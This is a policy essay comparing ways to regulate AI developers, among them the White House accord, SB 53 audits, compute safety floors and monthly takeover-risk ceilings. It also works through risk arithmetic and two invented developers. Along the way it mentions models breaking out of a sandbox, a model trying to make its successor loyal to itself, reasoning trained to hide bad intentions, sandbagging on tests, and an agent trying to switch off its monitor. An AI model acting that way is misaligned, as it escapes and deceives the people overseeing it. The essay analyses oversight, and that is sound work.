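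The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. An executive order from June 2026 lets officials spend up to a month before release vetting the most advanced models for national security risks, but Newsday (2026) reports that developers can decline. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

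The Accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an outside evaluator or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire a firm to review controls that the same firm had helped design, or could leave its biggest risks out of the review. She is right about the gap, though her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards.

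The AI Safety Index covers more kinds of evidence than any of these rules. In July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, choosing their own weights. Anthropic received a C+ overall, with grades ranging from B+ for sharing information to D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. A reader who cares mainly about losing control of AI would therefore rate the company much lower than its overall grade.

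The reviewers, who had evidence only up to 3 June, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. In July, its models broke out of their sandbox. The grade may still have been fair, because this category covers how thoroughly a company tests its models, not how the models behave. Four companies didn't answer the institute's survey. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers modify their models.

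### What an audit against a company's own framework can settle

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this rating required special safeguards against the model doing something like sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53.

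In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The state's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

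An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could determine which safeguards the company had in place on the release date and whether it had completed its own testing. The auditor could also give an opinion on what the framework required, though only a court could settle that.

It is harder to determine whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An auditor would need a better test to settle the question.

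Even a complete audit wouldn't show whether releasing the model was safe enough. If OpenAI's framework had never mentioned the special safeguards, the company would clearly have complied, even though the model would have been just as dangerous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a low bar because companies can choose their own plan.

SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. A law that penalises companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less and use vaguer wording. But without SB 53, OpenAI would have had no legal duty to follow its framework.

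### The case for a floor

A legislature could avoid this problem by setting the standard itself. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that companies devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25 percent to transparent safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. It suggested starting with a minimum of about 5 percent for safety research while regulators work out the details.

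Even a 5 percent floor might require more safety computing than Anthropic was doing in July, when safety work used perhaps 4 percent of its total computing power. If that figure is right, a 25 percent floor would require roughly six times as much.

Supporters of a compute floor argue that auditors can count chip-hours and check whether a company has published the results, so nobody has to decide how dangerous the company is. But someone still has to check whether the work a company labels as safety research really is safety research. The publication rule may also make the research less relevant to companies' real models, because companies won't want to use their best code in experiments if it will leak to competitors. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to keep particular details secret, which would protect useful work but leave outsiders with less to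 check.

Another argument for a floor is that it is hard to abuse. The same percentage applies to every company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. An official could bribe or threaten a risk assessor, and nobody could prove that the estimate was biased. Officials could also take bribes to ignore a company's false compute figures, but investigators would have records to compare. The drawback is that a careful developer must meet the same percentage as a reckless one.

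A floor also protects research that takes years to produce results. A company that has to lower its risk next month will buy monitors and restrict its agents' access. It has little reason to study how to control models far more capable than its current ones. A floor would give it computing power that it couldn't use for much else. However, a floor guarantees only the computing power, and in Gan's model more of it hardly reduced the risk if safety research was unproductive.

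### The case for a ceiling

The AI Futures Project considers a limit on assessed risk the better rule if regulators can run it well. It argues mainly that computing power matters only because of its effect on risk, so the law should target risk directly. But assessors can only estimate risk, so this limit also relies on a proxy, and one that is much harder to check than a count of chip-hours.

A risk ceiling rewards any fix that works, however much compute it uses. Suppose a developer catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. A compute floor would let the developer keep using the model as long as it met its quota, while a risk ceiling would probably require it to withdraw the model or prove that the problem was under control. Under the ceiling, the developer would also get credit for giving somebody the authority to switch off a dangerous model, which needs no chips,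 or for using a safer method that needs ten times as many chips as the alternative.

Assessors have to be able to tell whether a developer has reduced the risk or only made the evidence look better. A developer could lower its estimated risk by training its model not to mention bad intentions in its written reasoning, much as Google accidentally trained a model not to mention its shortcuts. A ceiling on estimated risk would reward this training unless assessors knew about it.

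The timing of a slowdown also favours a ceiling on risk. A fixed limit on research computing delays progress throughout, and most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. Suppose a developer at full speed would need 12 months for an early stage of AI progress and 6 months for a later, more dangerous one. Halving its speed throughout would stretch these to 24 and 12 months. Running the early stage at full speed and the later one at a quarter of full speed would take 12 and 24 months. Both plans take 36 months, but the second gives people twice as long to study the most capable models.

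Slowing capability research late is compatible with Gan's finding that safety computing does more good early, because a developer can still do most of its safety research early. The AI Futures Project concedes that slowing down early may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the company's models, because there would be less for them to take.

### Where the 1 percent comes from

The AI Futures Project offers its figure of 1 percent a month as an illustration. Like Gan's model, it starts from 18 months at full speed between automated coding and AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project guesses that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. It calculates that this averages roughly 1 percent a month when spread over three companies.

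If three companies each run a 1 percent risk of a takeover every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58 percent. That leaves a 42 percent chance of a takeover. The result depends heavily on the number of companies and months.

| Companies | Months | Combined risk at 1 percent each per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 42% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% |
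| 6 | 18 | 66% |

A monthly ceiling therefore doesn't limit the total risk. If it makes companies take 30 months instead of 18, and they stay at the ceiling throughout, the total rises to 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent over 30 months would require a ceiling of about 0.57 percent. A government could deal with this by setting a total risk budget for the industry, but then it would have to divide the budget among the companies.

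The 1 percent is also an average, and the project would allow a higher risk in the worst month. A company could run a risk of 0.5 percent a month for a year, then 2 percent a month for six months, and its total risk would be almost exactly the same as at a steady 1 percent. A monthly maximum of 1 percent would forbid those last six months.

The AI Futures Project calls its threshold "enormously high". Per hour, it is nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. It's hard to defend 1 percent as an acceptable risk. The project argues that companies would run a greater risk without the rule, so the threshold is only as credible as the 75 percent estimate it started from.

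### Transparency first

The Institute for Progress would not impose either rule yet. It thinks there is reasonably good evidence that AI is automating AI research, but that it is less clear how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It also warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. It wants companies to publish more about automated research, and Congress to require transparency about risk management and incidents. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to receive at least $84 million a year.

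The institute proposes that policymakers specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what thresholds. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, researching how to make models safer, or protecting society from the consequences.

This approach is attractive because people who disagree about the future can support the same rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever automate research can accept a threshold because she expects companies never to reach it. The Institute for Progress also wants any early policy to have low costs or clear benefits even if the danger never arises, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Publishing compute shares would probably meet both conditions. A 25 percent safety floor would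 be expensive if the danger turned out to be small, though it would bind reckless and cautious companies equally.

With thresholds, however, the dispute becomes whether a company has crossed them. METR and Anthropic disagreed about this in 2026, when METR thought the company's July models might have passed its early warning threshold. If progress accelerates sharply, a government could still be studying the evidence about one threshold when a company crosses the next.

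Both the AI Futures Project and the Institute for Progress would wait for a threshold before slowing companies aggressively. For the AI Futures Project, that threshold is roughly the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its team's median estimates for reaching it range from 2027 to 2030. It would still start testing a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent immediately, because regulators need practice. The Institute for Progress would meanwhile build government expertise and tools for verifying what companies do. Disclosing how companies use their chips would help with both plans.

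### Combining the measures

A regulator could combine inputs and results by adjusting a compute floor according to how fast models improve. Suppose it wants a capability index to rise by no more than one point a month, and a company that uses 20 percent of its chips for capability research is gaining two. If progress is proportional to computing power, which is a simplification, the regulator can cut the company's allowance to 10 percent. If AI agents then make each chip twice as productive, progress returns to two points a month, and the regulator can cut the allowance to 5 percent without knowing what caused the acceleration.

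It does need a good measurement, which is difficult to get. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, reasonable methods put the company's pace at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace. By the same arithmetic, returning to the earlier pace would mean cutting capability computing by 9 percent on the lowest estimate and 66 percent on the highest. Companies would also have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project suggests keeping some benchmarks private, training models further on research tasks to reveal hidden ability, and using AI auditors to look for signs that a company has trained its models to underperform.

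A more modest design treats inputs as a warning sign. Suppose one developer in ten is seriously neglecting safety, and the safety share falls sharply at 60 percent of those developers and 15 percent of the others. A sharp fall then raises the chance of neglect from 10 to 31 percent. That is enough to justify sending an assessor but too weak to justify a fine, because about seven in ten developers with a sharp fall would be innocent. Developers would have less reason to manipulate the figure if regulators used it only to decide when to ask questions, though some would keep it steady to avoid being asked.

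Companies would also need to face penalties for publishing false figures. SB 53 already bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework. If companies put compute disclosures in their frameworks, Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards would check the figures much more carefully.

SB 53's penalties are probably too small to deter companies from misreporting their safety spending. DLA Piper puts the maximum for a first violation at $1 million. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, passed off 5 percent of its $4 billion research computing budget as safety work, the maximum fine would be half a percent of the $200 million it misreported. The law also excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A company with rough records could easily rely on this defence,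 so a disclosure rule would have to specify which records to keep. Both weaknesses are good reasons to move the figures to financial filings, as Dean and Larsen propose.

Liability works better for factual claims than for forecasts. A court can establish that an agent had internet access when the company said it didn't, but can hardly establish that a risk estimate of 0.4 percent was false, even if a disaster follows. Under a risk ceiling, companies should therefore be liable for the accuracy of the facts they give assessors, such as how many incidents they found and how often the monitors were switched off.

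### Two developers

Two invented developers, Alder and Rowan, show how these designs would work. Alder uses 26 percent of its computing power for published safety research, 71 percent for customers and 3 percent for capability research. But it keeps using an agent that has twice tried to switch off its monitor, and assessors put its risk of a takeover at 2.4 percent a month. Rowan uses 6 percent for published safety research, 70 percent for customers and 24 percent for capability research. It withdraws misbehaving models within a day and gives its agents no internet access, and assessors put its risk at 0.4 percent a month.

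| Rule | Alder | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Follow your own framework | Depends on what it promised | Depends on what it promised |
| Safety floor of 25% | Passes | Fails |
| Risk ceiling of 1% a month | Fails | Passes |
| Both of these | Fails | Fails |
| Safety floor of 5%, risk ceiling of 1% | Fails | Passes |

The 25 percent floor would make Rowan move 19 percentage points of its computing power into safety research, almost certainly from its capability work. That could well make Rowan safer, but it would do nothing about Alder's agent, which is the more urgent danger. A floor adjusted by measured capability could make this worse, because Rowan's models would probably improve faster, so the regulator would tighten the rules for Rowan and relax them for Alder.

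Alder's high spending might be a response to its problems, much as a hospital with very sick patients needs more nurses. Punishing Alder for spending a lot and getting poor results would be a mistake if its researchers were working on the fault the assessors found. Its published research may also make Rowan's models safer, but Alder would get no credit for that under a ceiling on each company's own risk.

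The ceiling leads to the right verdicts here only because the assessors' estimates are accurate. If they had overestimated Alder's risk by a factor of three and underestimated Rowan's by the same factor, Alder's true risk would be 0.8 percent and Rowan's 1.2 percent, and both verdicts would be wrong. Errors of that size are quite plausible when nobody has ever observed the event.

A low floor with a ceiling is the most sensible of these combinations. It stops Alder from using its spending as a defence, and it requires Rowan to do at least some research that will help with later models. An assessor should still ask about Rowan's low safety share. Its strict controls might explain the good results, or its models might not yet have been capable enough to cause trouble. In the second case, the 0.4 percent could be out of date as soon as Rowan trained a better model.
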